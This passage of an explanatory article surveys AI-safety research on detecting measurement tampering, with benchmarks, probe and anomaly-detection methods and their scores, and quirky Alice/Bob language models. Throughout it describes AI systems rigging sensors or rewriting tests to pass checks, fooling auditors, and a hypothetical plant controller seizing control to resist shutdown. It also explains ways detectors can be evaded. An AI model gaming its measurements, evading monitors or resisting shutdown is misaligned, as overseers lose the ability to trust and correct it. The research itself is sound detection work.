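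GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 rewrites the passage. GPT-4 then answers the questions about the result and judges whether the original passage meets the last condition. The researchers wrote 50 conditions and 77 kinds of change. For each of the three measured features, five of these changes are close imitations that never occur in trusted cases.

This setup is designed so that three separate things have to go wrong together. The team considered that realistic, and hoped that a model would have to represent each of the three individually. They also wanted the imitations to differ from the genuine changes, so that a model predicting the rewritten text would need to treat them differently. They explained a further requirement, about the structure of the model's computation, less clearly, and noted in an appendix that they had trouble explaining it even in person.

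The dataset has 5,313 training cases. A quarter are trusted, and 2 percent, or about 106, are fake positives. Fake positives make up 21 percent of the 1,475 validation cases.

### Function correctness

In the fourth dataset, the outcome is whether a short Python function does what its description requires, and the measurements are the results of 5 to 10 tests. The paper illustrates a fake positive with a simplified example that has only two tests. The function, called add, should return the sum of its two arguments, and the tests check that add(1, 1) is 2 and that add(2, 2) is 4. A function that ignores its second argument and returns twice its first passes both tests.

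The function passes both tests, because 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. But 2x equals x + y only when x and y are the same, as they are in both tests. Given 1 and 3, the function returns 2 instead of 4.

This example involves no tampering. Both tests ran as written and correctly showed that the function gave the right answer for those inputs. They are a weak measure, and a third test with two different numbers would have exposed the mistake. Extra tests would help much less against a program that rewrites any tests it finds, as some coding agents now do. The example also doesn't fit Roger and colleagues' definition of tampering very well, because two such similar tests can easily fail together by chance.

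An AI system wrote 38,215 of the programming problems, and another 10,974 came from two existing collections, APPS and MBPP. The researchers had to add the AI-written problems, which were easier, because even a model with 16 billion parameters struggled to predict test results when it trained only on APPS and MBPP. They treated GPT-4's programs as correct solutions to the AI-written problems and estimated that fewer than 5 percent were wrong. AI systems also wrote functions meant to fail some of the tests but not all, for example by mishandling an unusual input.

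The trusted set consists of functions with four lines or fewer, excluding incorrect ones that passed at least one test. This exclusion ensures that the tests on the remaining functions always agree with the outcome, but it also makes short functions look more trustworthy than they are. The function that returns 2x is short enough to qualify, at two lines, but this rule would have excluded it.

With its proportions adjusted, the dataset has 113,560 training cases. A tenth of these are trusted, and 5 percent of the rest are fake positives. Of the 11,706 validation cases, 40 percent are fake positives.

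### How well the datasets meet their own criteria

Roger and colleagues needed a model that predicts the measurements well, since their methods start from one, so they chose the smallest model they considered accurate enough for each dataset. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, which here is the chance that the model scores a good measurement higher than a bad one.

| Dataset | Model size (parameters) | Prediction of individual measurements (AUROC) | Failed tampering leaves strong evidence |
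|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 350 million | 0.97 | yes, but less realistically |
| Generated stories | 1.4 billion | 0.92 | yes |
| Text properties | 7 billion | 0.84 | no |
| Function correctness | 2 billion | 0.77 | no |

They also wanted the outcome to be recoverable from the model, which they checked by training further models with the hidden outcomes as labels. On the stories, a probe trained this way was close to perfect, so a detector that does badly there has failed to use available information. On function correctness, even models trained with the right answers did poorly, so a low score on that dataset may reflect the weakness of the underlying model more than that of the detector.

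The model also had to need to work out the outcome in order to predict the measurements. Otherwise its activations might contain no information about the outcome for a detector to find. The researchers had no simple test for this and relied on intuition. The diamond dataset seems plausibly to meet the requirement, because a model that tracks what is in the vault can use that to predict all three readings. It is much less clear that function correctness does. To predict that the faulty add function passes its first test, a model only has to double 1 and compare the result with 2, without considering whether the function adds its arguments.

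The table's last column concerns tampering attempts that only partly succeed, the feature that gave the researchers most hope. Such attempts may leave the measurements in conflict, and a detector might learn from those conflicts what tampering looks like. In the stories, for instance, the auditor might see a forged balance on the website and then hear the true one over the telephone. But even in the stories, a conflict doesn't show who caused it, since outsiders may have been trying to make an honest system look bad.

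In the other two datasets, measurements often conflict without any tampering. A rewritten passage can mention a film without sounding joyful. A programmer's honest mistake can make a function fail two tests and pass six, and 45 percent of the untrusted functions pass some tests and fail others. Roger and colleagues thought the lack of strong evidence of tampering made these two datasets "considerably less realistic". Their detectors also did worse on them, and they could not tell whether the methods or the datasets were the cause.

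It is hard to say which of the four datasets is the best test. Function correctness is closest to a problem that developers face, except that the model is given the tests in advance. However, its fake positives are mostly coding errors. The tampering in the stories has the most realistic structure, but the events are imaginary and another language model labels what is true in them. The diamond programs have clear outcomes and literal tampering, but their setting is unrealistic. A method that worked on all four would be more convincing than one that did very well on only one.

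All four datasets have the limitation that their cases are fixed, so no system learns from the detector's decisions and changes its behaviour to avoid detection. The researchers recommended training an AI system with rewards for good measurements, then testing whether a detector could help train it to do the task without tampering. Such a system would also need to understand the tampering well enough to carry it out, whereas a model that reads someone else's program or story might not understand it at all.

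Roger and colleagues trained small models even though GPT-4, which had supplied the answers, could solve the stories. They expected that asking a large model would fail in the cases that matter most, where the model has information that people lack. If asked whether the diamond is safe, a language model might then answer as the human simulator would, because its training text contains no examples of questions whose answers required superhuman understanding. They regarded small models trained on measurements as a better analogy for these cases, because what those models learn doesn't come from imitating people.

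### Criticism and later use

One researcher who later used the benchmark welcomed it as a shared way for different branches of alignment research to compare their methods, but found some of the tasks especially convoluted. The researcher also thought the boundary between measurement tampering and other kinds of reward hacking was too vague. If the label depends on how developers happen to write the reward, it is hard to say what makes tampering a distinct problem. The function dataset supports this complaint, because its fake positives come from incomplete tests.

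The researcher also thought the team had overstated the problem's importance. Detecting tampering helps only where people can build several robust measurements of what they want, and the researcher doubted that this is possible for most of the important tasks people will give advanced AI. Roger and colleagues had claimed that it is possible for "many tasks", while conceding that some things would be hard or expensive to measure. The two sides disagree largely about how much valuable work can be divided into the concrete, short-term results that the team's approach covers.

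Another reader asked about effects outside the measured area. For example, an AI system that runs a power plant might generate all the electricity its owners want and also seize control elsewhere to prevent anyone from shutting the plant down. The team replied that a gradual takeover would take many actions, and that early ones would probably have measurable effects in the small part of the world the system could reach. They classed a sudden escape separately, as a high-stakes failure. The reply depends on sensors that would detect an escape in progress, and the reader had trouble imagining what those would be.

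Few researchers used the benchmark at first. The critic who found the tasks convoluted counted only two citations of the paper and suggested that simpler datasets and a conference submission would have helped. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later used the benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, treating tampering as an example of a broader problem in which two features coincide in all the labelled data and differ only in new, unlabelled data. In the trusted set, for example, the diamond's presence coincides with good camera images of it. They reported competitive results on the benchmark without using any of the measurements from the untrusted set.

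The 2023 datasets were designed for models with 350 million to 16 billion parameters, and current coding models could probably predict the test results in the function dataset far more easily. Scores from 2023 are useful for comparing methods on the same model but are a poor guide to how well those methods would work on a frontier system.

A later set of tests has a related but simpler structure. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), again including Roger, studied how to get true answers from language models when people can label only easy examples. They used models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The labelled set contained simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the unlabelled sets included solutions to mathematics problems and sequences of computer commands that might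 be malicious.

In one experiment, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. A method could then detect the character's opinion instead of the truth, much as a tampering detector can detect the measurements instead of the outcome. But the experiment has no measurements to corrupt, and the character's opinion is unrelated to the truth, whereas the measurements in a trusted set match the outcome perfectly.

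Canavan and colleagues also varied how rare the bad cases were, using training sets in which 50, 99 or 100 percent of the command sequences were safe. The 2023 datasets had a fixed share of fake positives, between 2 and 13 percent of the training data. A developer who suspects tampering doesn't know that share, which could be close to zero. None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tried performed reliably across their three challenges, which also included questions with no definite answer.

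## The detection methods tried on those datasets and how they scored

A detector for these datasets has to separate real positives from fake ones without seeing any case labelled as fake. Roger and colleagues tested seven methods. The best was a probe trained on failed tampering attempts, which reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on the stories. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines.

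### Two reasons for hope

If an AI system fails to stop a thief from taking a diamond, every camera shows an empty pedestal, but if it tries to rig the cameras and fails, one may show a diamond while another shows none. Tampering therefore carries a risk of conflicting measurements that an honest plan mostly lacks. Roger and colleagues hoped to use this difference to recognise tampering even when it succeeds and leaves no trace.

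Researchers can't inspect all the ways a plan might have gone wrong, but they can inspect a model trained to predict the measurements. The argument therefore depends on that model representing conflicting measurements as a real possibility, even for a successful tampering plan. The researchers weren't sure this idea is fully coherent, and they noted that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail.

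The other reason for hope is that untouched cameras agree because they all record the same diamond, whereas a tamperer has to make them agree. A model that predicts both situations correctly might use different internal processes for each, which is Christiano's idea of the normal reason applied to several sensors.

The researchers illustrated this with an imaginary analyst called Rob the Robot, who understands exactly how the predictor works on trusted cases but knows nothing else. Rob follows the calculation behind the predicted shine reading and then tries to deduce the other two readings. If the calculation passes through the part of the model that determines whether the diamond is in the vault, Rob can deduce that the hardness and the printed description will also look right. If it passes through a rewritten shine function, he cannot infer the other two readings. This only works if the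 model determines once where the diamond is and uses the answer for all three predictions. If the model handles untrusted cases with entirely different mechanisms, Rob could not deduce the other readings on real positives either.

Neither argument works with only a single yes-or-no reading, but one video camera could be enough, because a forger would have to keep many frames consistent with each other.

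### The model that predicts the measurements

Most of the methods start from the same fine-tuned language model. It reads the text of a case and gives probabilities p₁, …, p_k that each measurement is good. It also gives p₀, the probability that all of them are good, at the last position in the text. Each probability comes from a probe on the model's activations, and the probes and the model were trained together.

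Training penalises confident mistakes. If the model gives probability p to something that turns out to be true, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. If it turns out to be false, the penalty is −log(1 − p). Write L(p, t) for this penalty, where t is 1 for true and 0 for false, and let A be 1 if all the measurements are good and 0 otherwise. With T for the trusted set and U for the untrusted set, the training minimises the average over T and U of

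L(p₀, A) + L(p₁, m₁) + … + L(p_k, m_k).

This formula doesn't include the outcome y. A is 1 for both real and fake positives, so the model isn't directly trained to distinguish them. Any difference in how it processes them has to come from the intermediate computations behind its predictions.

The researchers took activations from the last position, where they thought information about the outcome was most likely to be. The model learned to answer "are all the measurements good?" at that same position, so the activations certainly contain that answer too, and a new probe can easily pick it up instead of the outcome.

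The team tuned its training settings based on how well the models predicted measurements, but it used the hidden outcomes to choose which methods to include in the main part of the paper. Those methods may therefore look slightly better than an unselected set would.

### The simple baselines

One baseline ignores the untrusted set. The researchers attached a probe to a pretrained language model that had not learned to predict the measurements, then trained both to minimise the average of L(p₀, A) over T. The trusted labels fit the outcome and the measurements equally well, so the method depends on the outcome being easier to compute than the measurements and on the untrusted cases not being too different from the trusted ones. In the vault programs, starting from the measurement predictor worked slightly better. This surprised the researchers, since a model that already predicts trusted measurements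 well should have little left to learn from them.

Another baseline uses the measurement predictor as the detector and ranks cases by p₀. Training pushes p₀ towards 1 on every fake positive in the untrusted set, so this baseline can only help if elaborate tampering leaves the model less sure of its prediction.

A third method freezes the measurement predictor and trains only a new probe, again by minimising L(p₀, A) over T. Other researchers had used a similar procedure to correct image classifiers that rely on misleading backgrounds. Here the frozen model may contain useful information about the outcome, but the trusted labels still don't determine which feature the probe uses.

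### Probing for evidence of tampering

The most successful method trains a probe on the frozen predictor to answer a different question. The training data are the trusted set, which contains no tampering, and the untrusted cases whose measurements conflict, where tampering has probably failed. If C stands for those conflicting cases, the probe minimises the average over T and C of

L(p₀, z),

where z is 1 if the measurements agree and 0 if they conflict. All other untrusted cases are absent from the training.

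For example, in the fake positive vault program from the previous section, the protector puts a rock in front of the diamond and rewrites the shine reading and the printed description, and then the robber takes the diamond. Suppose another program is identical except that the protector doesn't rewrite the shine reading. The rock is hard but dull, so the shine reading is bad while the other two measurements look fine.

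| Program | Measurements | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted: nobody touches the diamond | all good | labelled 1 |
| Trusted: the robber takes the diamond | all bad | labelled 1 |
| Untrusted: rock, with only the description rewritten | conflict | labelled 0 |
| Untrusted: rock, with shine and description rewritten | all good | none |
| Untrusted: the robber takes a piece of glass | all good | none |

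Because the trusted theft has the label 1, the probe can't succeed just by checking for a diamond. It has to detect something that the botched rigging has and the plain theft lacks. If it learns to recognise rigging, it will rank this pair correctly, giving the complete version of the rock trick a low score and the program with the glass a high one. But it might also learn to recognise any action that never occurs in trusted programs, and it would then give low scores to many real positives too.

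One variation added untrusted cases whose measurements are all bad, with the label 1. It worked about as well as the original method on the vault programs but not on the stories. Adding untrusted cases whose measurements are all good failed, because every fake positive then entered the training data labelled as untampered. Adjusting the whole model instead of just the probe made results worse on the vault programs and on text properties.

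### Dirtiness probing

For dirtiness probing, the researchers trained a probe to tell trusted positives, labelled 1, from untrusted positives, labelled 0, without using conflicts. In the vault programs, 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones are all labelled 0. The method relies on the fakes differing more from the trusted positives than the real ones do, so the probe should separate them more confidently.

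The probe could meet this objective using differences unrelated to tampering. For example, the trusted stories are in very simple English, so a probe that recognised long sentences would do well in training. The researchers hoped to avoid this by reading the activations at the point where the model predicts the combined measurement, where anything unusual is more likely to concern the measurements. They left out cases with bad measurements, which are unusual for other reasons.

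### Probing after concept erasure

Probing after concept erasure (PACE) tries to remove the misleading answer before training the probe. The researchers took the average activations of untrusted cases whose measurements were all good and subtracted the average for the remaining untrusted cases. The result is a direction **d** that separates good measurements from bad. They scaled it to length 1, giving **n**, and replaced every list of activations **a** with

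**a** − (**a** · **n**)**n**,

which removes whatever part of **a** lies along **d**. They then trained a probe on the trusted set in the usual way, hoping that the outcome was the best clue left.

Suppose the model represents each case by two numbers. The first is 1 if all the measurements are good, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. If a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, as in the vault programs, the average of the untrusted positives is (1, 0.8). If every case with a bad measurement is at (0, 0), then **d** is also (1, 0.8).

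| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real positive | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) |
| Fake positive | (1, 0) | (0.39, −0.49) |
| Diamond gone, measurements bad | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A probe trained on trusted cases gives higher scores in the direction from (0, 0) towards (−0.10, 0.12). The fake positives lie in exactly the opposite direction, so they score even lower than an obviously empty vault.

If the untrusted set contained no fakes, its positives would average (1, 1), and the projection would move real positives to (0, 0) as well, leaving the trusted probe nothing to learn from. The projection leaves nearly three times as much distance between the trusted cases when half the positives are fake as when a fifth are. This may help explain why PACE did best in the team's experiments when fake positives were common relative to real ones. On the same programs, dirtiness probing and probing for evidence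 of tampering remained accurate at every proportion the team tried.

### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning adjusts the whole predictor and is the team's attempt to exploit the cause of agreement between measurements. Suppose the model predicts a good reading from sensor i if the diamond is there or if someone has rigged that sensor. It could then predict that all three readings are good in either of two ways:

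1. The diamond is there, or someone has rigged sensors 1, 2 and 3.
2. Sensor 1 will look good, and sensor 2 will look good, and sensor 3 will look good.

These are logically equivalent, so nobody could tell them apart from the model's predictions. But if the model uses the rule in line 1, there is a separate connection from rigging to p₀, and further training might let it decay. Only fake positives need that connection. The researchers therefore stopped training p₀ on untrusted positives, while continuing to train the individual predictions on everything. With U⁺ for untrusted cases whose measurements are all good and U⁻ for the other untrusted cases, the objective is

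the average over T and U⁻ of L(p₀, A) + L(p₁, m₁) + … + L(p_k, m_k),
plus the average over U⁺ of L(p₁, m₁) + … + L(p_k, m_k).

The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its main text describes leaving out the untrusted cases with a bad measurement, while its formula omits untrusted positives. The version above comes from an appendix and is the only one that fits the reasoning.

The method fails if the model uses the rule in line 2, because trusted cases then also need p₀ to combine the three individual predictions, so every connection stays in use. Results on the vault programs give reason to doubt the explanation even where the method works. The method scored 0.89 with an extra term for individual measurements, which was supposed to preserve the model's structure. Training p₀ on everything except untrusted positives, without that term, scored 0.90, so the term made no useful difference.

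### Results on the vault programs and stories

For comparison, the researchers trained probes on the same activations with the true outcomes as labels. These probes give a rough upper bound on what a method could extract from the predictor. They also fine-tuned whole models on the true outcomes, which gives a looser upper bound because the models may learn something new during fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Best method | AUROC in 2023 | Compared with the ceiling |
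|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | evidence of tampering | 0.93 to 0.95 | small gap |
| Generated stories | evidence of tampering | 0.86 | large gap |
| Text properties | evidence of tampering | above the baselines | clearly short |
| Function correctness | simple baselines | low | large gap |

The score for the vault programs is a range because an appendix to the 2023 paper gives 0.93 for the method, whereas Daniels and colleagues cite the paper's result as 0.95. Dirtiness probing scored 0.91. PACE did slightly better than exclusion fine-tuning on average, but its scores varied more between the eight versions of the dataset.

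Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the methods came to the ceiling. They write in their results section that no method came close on the vault programs, but their summary table lists four that did, and in their discussion they write that the methods almost matched the ceiling on both the vault programs and the stories. The scores support "almost matched" for the vault programs but not for the stories. No AUROC can exceed 1, so the best method was at most 0.07 below the ceiling on the vault programs. On the stories, the ceiling was nearly 1, and a score of 0.86 means that about one pair in seven is in the wrong order.

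The vault scores were similar on programs built from kinds of action that the team had held out of training, which suggests that the detectors could catch some unfamiliar tricks. Every method did worse with smaller models that had seen little code, and so did the probes trained on true outcomes. With these models, the scores depended heavily on which actions were missing from the training data.

The team also showed that a developer could choose a threshold without labels. The scores of the positive vault programs formed two clusters, so the researchers fitted two bell curves to them and treated the lower curve as the fakes. They aimed to let through 5 percent of fake positives, and the actual rate was 3.8 percent for the tampering probe and 3.5 percent for the dirtiness probe. Real data may form more than two clusters, which would make it harder to choose a threshold this way.

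On the stories, dirtiness probing and PACE did somewhat worse than probing for evidence of tampering but still improved on the baselines. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked fake positives above real ones.

A probe trained on simple stories might learn, for instance, to favour plans that sound thorough and certain to satisfy the auditor. It could then rank an elaborate fraud above an honest business plan with some gaps. The researchers didn't identify which feature the probe actually learned. Reversing the ranking would improve the probe's detection score, but a developer without the true outcomes wouldn't know to reverse it.

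### When the model expects tampering to show

Probing for evidence of tampering was the best method, but it stopped working on the variant of the stories that included the notes about whether the auditor's checks would conflict.

This is because every training story with the label 0 now contained a note saying that the checks would conflict, and no trusted story did, so the probe could get all the training labels right from the note alone. In a fake positive the deception succeeds, so the note says that the checks will agree, and the probe classifies the story as clean. It has learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering, which is much like what the human simulator reports in place of the truth.

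Real plans don't usually come with such notes, but a sufficiently capable predictor might infer whether the tampering would show, and a system that tampers carefully would have good reason to do so. Training a whole model from scratch to recognise evidence of tampering, without first teaching it to predict measurements, worked much better, and some versions scored between 0.9 and 0.95. The team presumed that learning to predict untrusted measurements had made the model track whether evidence would appear. This is a problem for an approach that starts from a good measurement predictor.

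On the easier version of the stories, both the tampering probe and the dirtiness probe solved the task as far as the team could measure. The team also gave the probe GPT-4's direct predictions of whether the auditor would notice something suspicious, in addition to the conflicts, but this made no significant difference.

### Text properties and function correctness

On the text properties dataset, the tampering probe and the dirtiness probe both beat chance and the simple baselines. The tampering probe did notably better than the baselines, even though conflicting measurements in this dataset often have causes other than tampering.

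No method beat the baselines on function correctness, and the more elaborate ones did worse, which surprised the researchers. They mainly blamed the model, which was weak and predicted both test results and outcomes poorly. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found that probes trained on true outcomes did much better than the baselines. The activations therefore contained usable information that the methods failed to extract.

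The structure of the dataset probably contributed, since conflicting test results usually come from honest mistakes. Probing for evidence of tampering also labels the training cases unhelpfully, with 1 for trusted functions that fail every test and 0 for longer functions that fail only some. A probe that recognised faulty code in general would do badly in training, even though the final score rewards recognising faulty code.

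The reasoning behind exclusion fine-tuning may not apply either. If the model checks each test separately, as it could with the faulty add function, there may be no shared judgment about the function for the method to isolate.

### Daniels and colleagues' rerun in 2025

Daniels and colleagues repeated some of these experiments on the vault programs and the stories. Probing for evidence of tampering was again the best method, but it scored much higher this time, at 0.985 on the programs and 0.961 on the stories. They suspected that the increase came from small differences in how they trained the measurement predictor, such as the random starting weights and the order of the data, but could not rule out a more substantial cause. They also used a model with 1 billion parameters for the stories instead of 1.4 billion. They warned against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

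An improvement from 0.86 to 0.961 is larger than many of the differences between methods that researchers might want to study. The best method still ranks first, but its 2023 score on the stories now looks like a poor estimate of what it can do.

Their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), trains two classifiers to give the right answers on trusted cases and to disagree on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. The hope is that one comes to represent the outcome and the other the measurements.

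Let q be the first classifier's probability that the outcome is good and r the second's probability that the measurements are good. ACE ranks the untrusted cases in each batch by (1 − q)r, which is high when the outcome seems bad and the measurements good. If q is 0.6 and r is 0.8, this comes to 0.32. If q is 0.9 and r is 0.95, it is only 0.095, so the training would select the first case before the second. For the selected cases it then minimises

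−log(1 − q) − log r,

which pushes q towards 0 and r towards 1. Only this kind of disagreement counts, because a good outcome almost never comes with bad measurements in these datasets.

ACE came within 0.01 of the tampering probe on the vault programs. On the stories it trailed the probe by more but still scored well above the two baselines, which were fine-tuning on the trusted set and using the measurement predictor directly. DivDis, an older method that trains classifiers to be statistically independent on the new data, also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE.

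Neither ACE nor DivDis needs any conflicting measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggested that this could make such methods useful against a system careful enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt. However, ACE needs a minimum rate of disagreement, which they set at 10 percent, close to the actual share of fake positives. If only 10 of 1,000 untrusted cases were fake, the method would still select about 100 and teach the classifiers to treat at least 90 of them wrongly. Daniels and colleagues proposed estimating the rate from how the method's average penalty on held-out cases changes as the minimum rises, but they used true labels to choose the cut-off for this estimate. The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

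They did not test text properties or function correctness, where the 2023 methods had done worst.

### Comparison with weak-to-strong generalization

In late 2023, researchers at OpenAI published experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, which means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it outperforms the supervisor. A small language model stood in for human annotators and labelled the data for a larger one. That December, members of the measurement tampering team argued that detecting measurement tampering was a special case of weak-to-strong generalization and more likely to be solvable than the general problem.

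In tampering detection, the measurements serve as the weak supervisor. An ordinary weak supervisor can be wrong because a question is too hard, but the measurements are assumed to be correct unless they are tampered with, so a detector only has to catch errors caused by tampering. The team conceded that solving the general problem would be more valuable.

The OpenAI researchers had found that training the strong model to be confident in its own answers, as well as to match the supervisor's labels, sometimes made it more accurate. This could work if the model represents the truth more prominently than the supervisor's opinion. The tampering team doubted that this would be true in the cases that worried them, because a model trained on human writing may represent people's beliefs very prominently, and a model trained to predict corrupt measurements may do the same with those measurements. They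 preferred to rely on the two features specific to tampering, the traces left by failed attempts and the different cause of agreement. They acknowledged that they had no precise definition of these features for deciding whether a given dataset has them.

One critic objected that there is usually no sharp line between wanted and unwanted behaviour. If developers penalise whatever they have defined as tampering, a system might find a plan that has most of the same effects but falls outside the definition. It would also have an incentive not to distinguish clearly between wanted and unwanted behaviour internally. A member of the team replied that tampering should differ clearly inside the model from honest ways of earning a high rating. He expected some borderline cases, but thought that with enough measurements these would rarely be catastrophic. Both agreed that the main danger lies in work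 that people can't supervise effectively, where tampering could earn a higher reward unnoticed.

The 2023 results somewhat support the team's argument, since its methods worked best on the two datasets with the clearest traces of failed tampering. But the underlying models also predicted the measurements well on those datasets, so either factor could explain the results. The team also wrote that it had no particular reason to expect the special features to disappear in models that focus on predicting measurements. The stories with added notes seem to provide such a reason, because the model's attention to whether tampering would show was enough to make the probe give wrong answers.

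## Anomaly detection in models trained to answer in two ways

The best detectors of 2023 learned from conflicting measurements, which can occur when tampering partly fails. Without such conflicts, a developer has only examples of normal behaviour and has to flag whatever departs from them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this situation. It uses language models fine-tuned to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice", and by a fixed faulty rule when it contains "Bob". Researchers can fit a detector to a model's activations on Alice's questions and check whether it flags Bob's.

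### Alice and Bob

The test has twelve sets of two-choice questions, each with its own rule for Bob. Asked whether a city is the capital of its region, Bob says yes if it is the region's largest city. Asked whether a review is positive, he answers based on whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words. When adding two numbers, he increases the first digit of the correct sum by one, so for him 12 + 14 is 36.

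| Statement | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 14 = 26 | true | false |
| 12 + 14 = 36 | false | true |
| 12 + 14 = 27 | false | false |

In the last row, both characters give the right answer, so only the model's internal computation could show which rule produced it. The vault's owners face the same problem.

Mallen and colleagues trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of the twelve sets, producing 96 quirky models. They also ranked the questions by difficulty, such as by the smaller number in a sum. The trusted set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter, because in practice people can verify only easy answers. The detector had to tell Bob's questions from Alice's within the hardest quarter. A detector that flagged every hard question would fail, since Alice's questions were hard too.

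Their detector used a probe at every layer, trained to predict the answer on Alice's easy questions. It combined the probes' outputs into one list and measured how unusual that list was compared with the lists from the trusted set. The mean AUROC was 0.95 with the best two of seven kinds of probe, and 0.90 with the worst. Scores were close to perfect on most datasets, but not on those about capitals, authors and school science (SciQ), where the models behaved much the same for both names.

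The probes' results on the ELK question were also encouraging. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones, the best type of probe recovered 75 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. So the models often still represented the correct answer while giving Bob's. Probes worked best on the middle layers. On later layers, they sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output, as the human simulator tracks what a person would believe.

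### Hiding the name

A detector could have scored perfectly on the anomaly detection test by picking up the name in the prompt, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". In 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. A detector that flagged unfamiliar names would therefore flag both kinds.

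In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared the two versions using Mistral 7B. The extra names left scores the same or lowered them, often by a lot, on every dataset except modular addition.

The change does not fully remove the problem. The model saw all 32 names during fine-tuning and had to learn which group each belonged to, so its activations may mark a name as Bob-like before it starts working on the question. A detector that finds this mark has found the trigger for the faulty rule, but not necessarily the model applying that rule.

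### How the detectors work

The simplest detector treats the trusted activations as a single cloud and measures how far a new case lies from its centre, allowing for the cloud's shape. To build it, one runs the model on the trusted questions, records the activations **x** at some layer, and computes their mean **μ** and their covariance matrix Σ, which captures how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new case is

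√((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)).

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.8 between them, so they usually rise and fall together.

| New case | Ordinary distance from the centre | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | 6.3 |

The case (1, −1) scores higher than (2, 2) because its two numbers have moved in opposite directions, even though it is closer to the centre and neither number is unusual on its own. A layer of Mistral 7B has 4,096 numbers. With fewer than 4,096 trusted cases, Σ has no inverse, so either the detector must use only the directions in which the trusted cases vary, or Σ must be adjusted slightly.

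Mahalanobis distance can go wrong when the trusted cases form several clouds, for example one for "true" answers and one for "false". A strange case halfway between them would sit near the overall mean and look normal. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing a case only with its k nearest trusted neighbours. Let d(x, o) be the distance from the case x to a neighbour o, and r(o) the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The density around x is

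1 / (average over the neighbours of max{d(x, o), r(o)}),

and the local outlier factor is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around x. If x is 6 units from its neighbours and they are about 2 units from theirs, the factor is about 3. If they are also about 6 units from theirs, it is about 1, and x looks normal.

Both of these detectors work online. The quantum entropy score, adapted from a defence against backdoors, works offline. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted cases have variance 1 in every direction, and then looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than that. If half the test cases are Bob's, and they all shift by 6 units in the same direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 10. Let λᵢ be the variance of the test batch along direction i, and zᵢ the position of a case along it, measured from the trusted mean.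 The score is

w₁z₁² + w₂z₂² + …,

with larger weights wᵢ where λᵢ is larger. Equal weights rank cases exactly as Mahalanobis distance does, while putting all the weight on the largest λᵢ ranks them by that direction alone. Weights proportional to e^(αλᵢ) move from the first extreme towards the second as α increases from 0.

A direction of high variance might reflect how hard a question is instead of whether the case is Bob-like. When EleutherAI plotted the activations of one middle layer for questions about whether a city has more than a certain population, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob-like cases from Alice-like ones, and the next direction separated easy questions from hard ones. If the order had been reversed, the score would have put the most weight on difficulty.

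Other detectors keep these scoring rules but change what they are applied to. Attribution patching, a technique from the researcher Neel Nanda, estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. Let S be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", **a** the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words), and **a′** that head's average output. Replacing **a** with **a′** would change S by roughly

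(**a′** − **a**) · ∂S/∂**a**.

If a head outputs 2 where its average is 0.5, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is −0.6. One can then apply Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to the list of effects for all the heads in a layer. This approach is closer to Christiano's proposal than the other detectors are, because it uses information about what produced the answer, not just the activations.

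A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Erik Jenner had suggested trying these features in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. The simplest anomaly score is the number of features that are active on a new case but were never active on a trusted one.

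### Results on two models

Johnston and colleagues tested these detectors on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model.

| Detector | Setting | Mean AUROC, Mistral 7B | Mean AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy, activations | offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
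| Local outlier factor, attribution effects | online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Count of new autoencoder features | online | not reported | 0.737 |

Small differences in this table mean little, since EleutherAI earlier reported 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, against 0.816 here. Results also depend heavily on the choice of layer. On the population questions in that earlier work, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.635 when the team used single layers but reached 1.000 when they combined the scores from all layers.

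Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, modelling it on the simple probes that Anthropic researchers had used to detect planted "sleeper agent" behaviour. The probe averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Mistral, mean of detectors | Mistral, best | Llama, mean of detectors | Llama, best |
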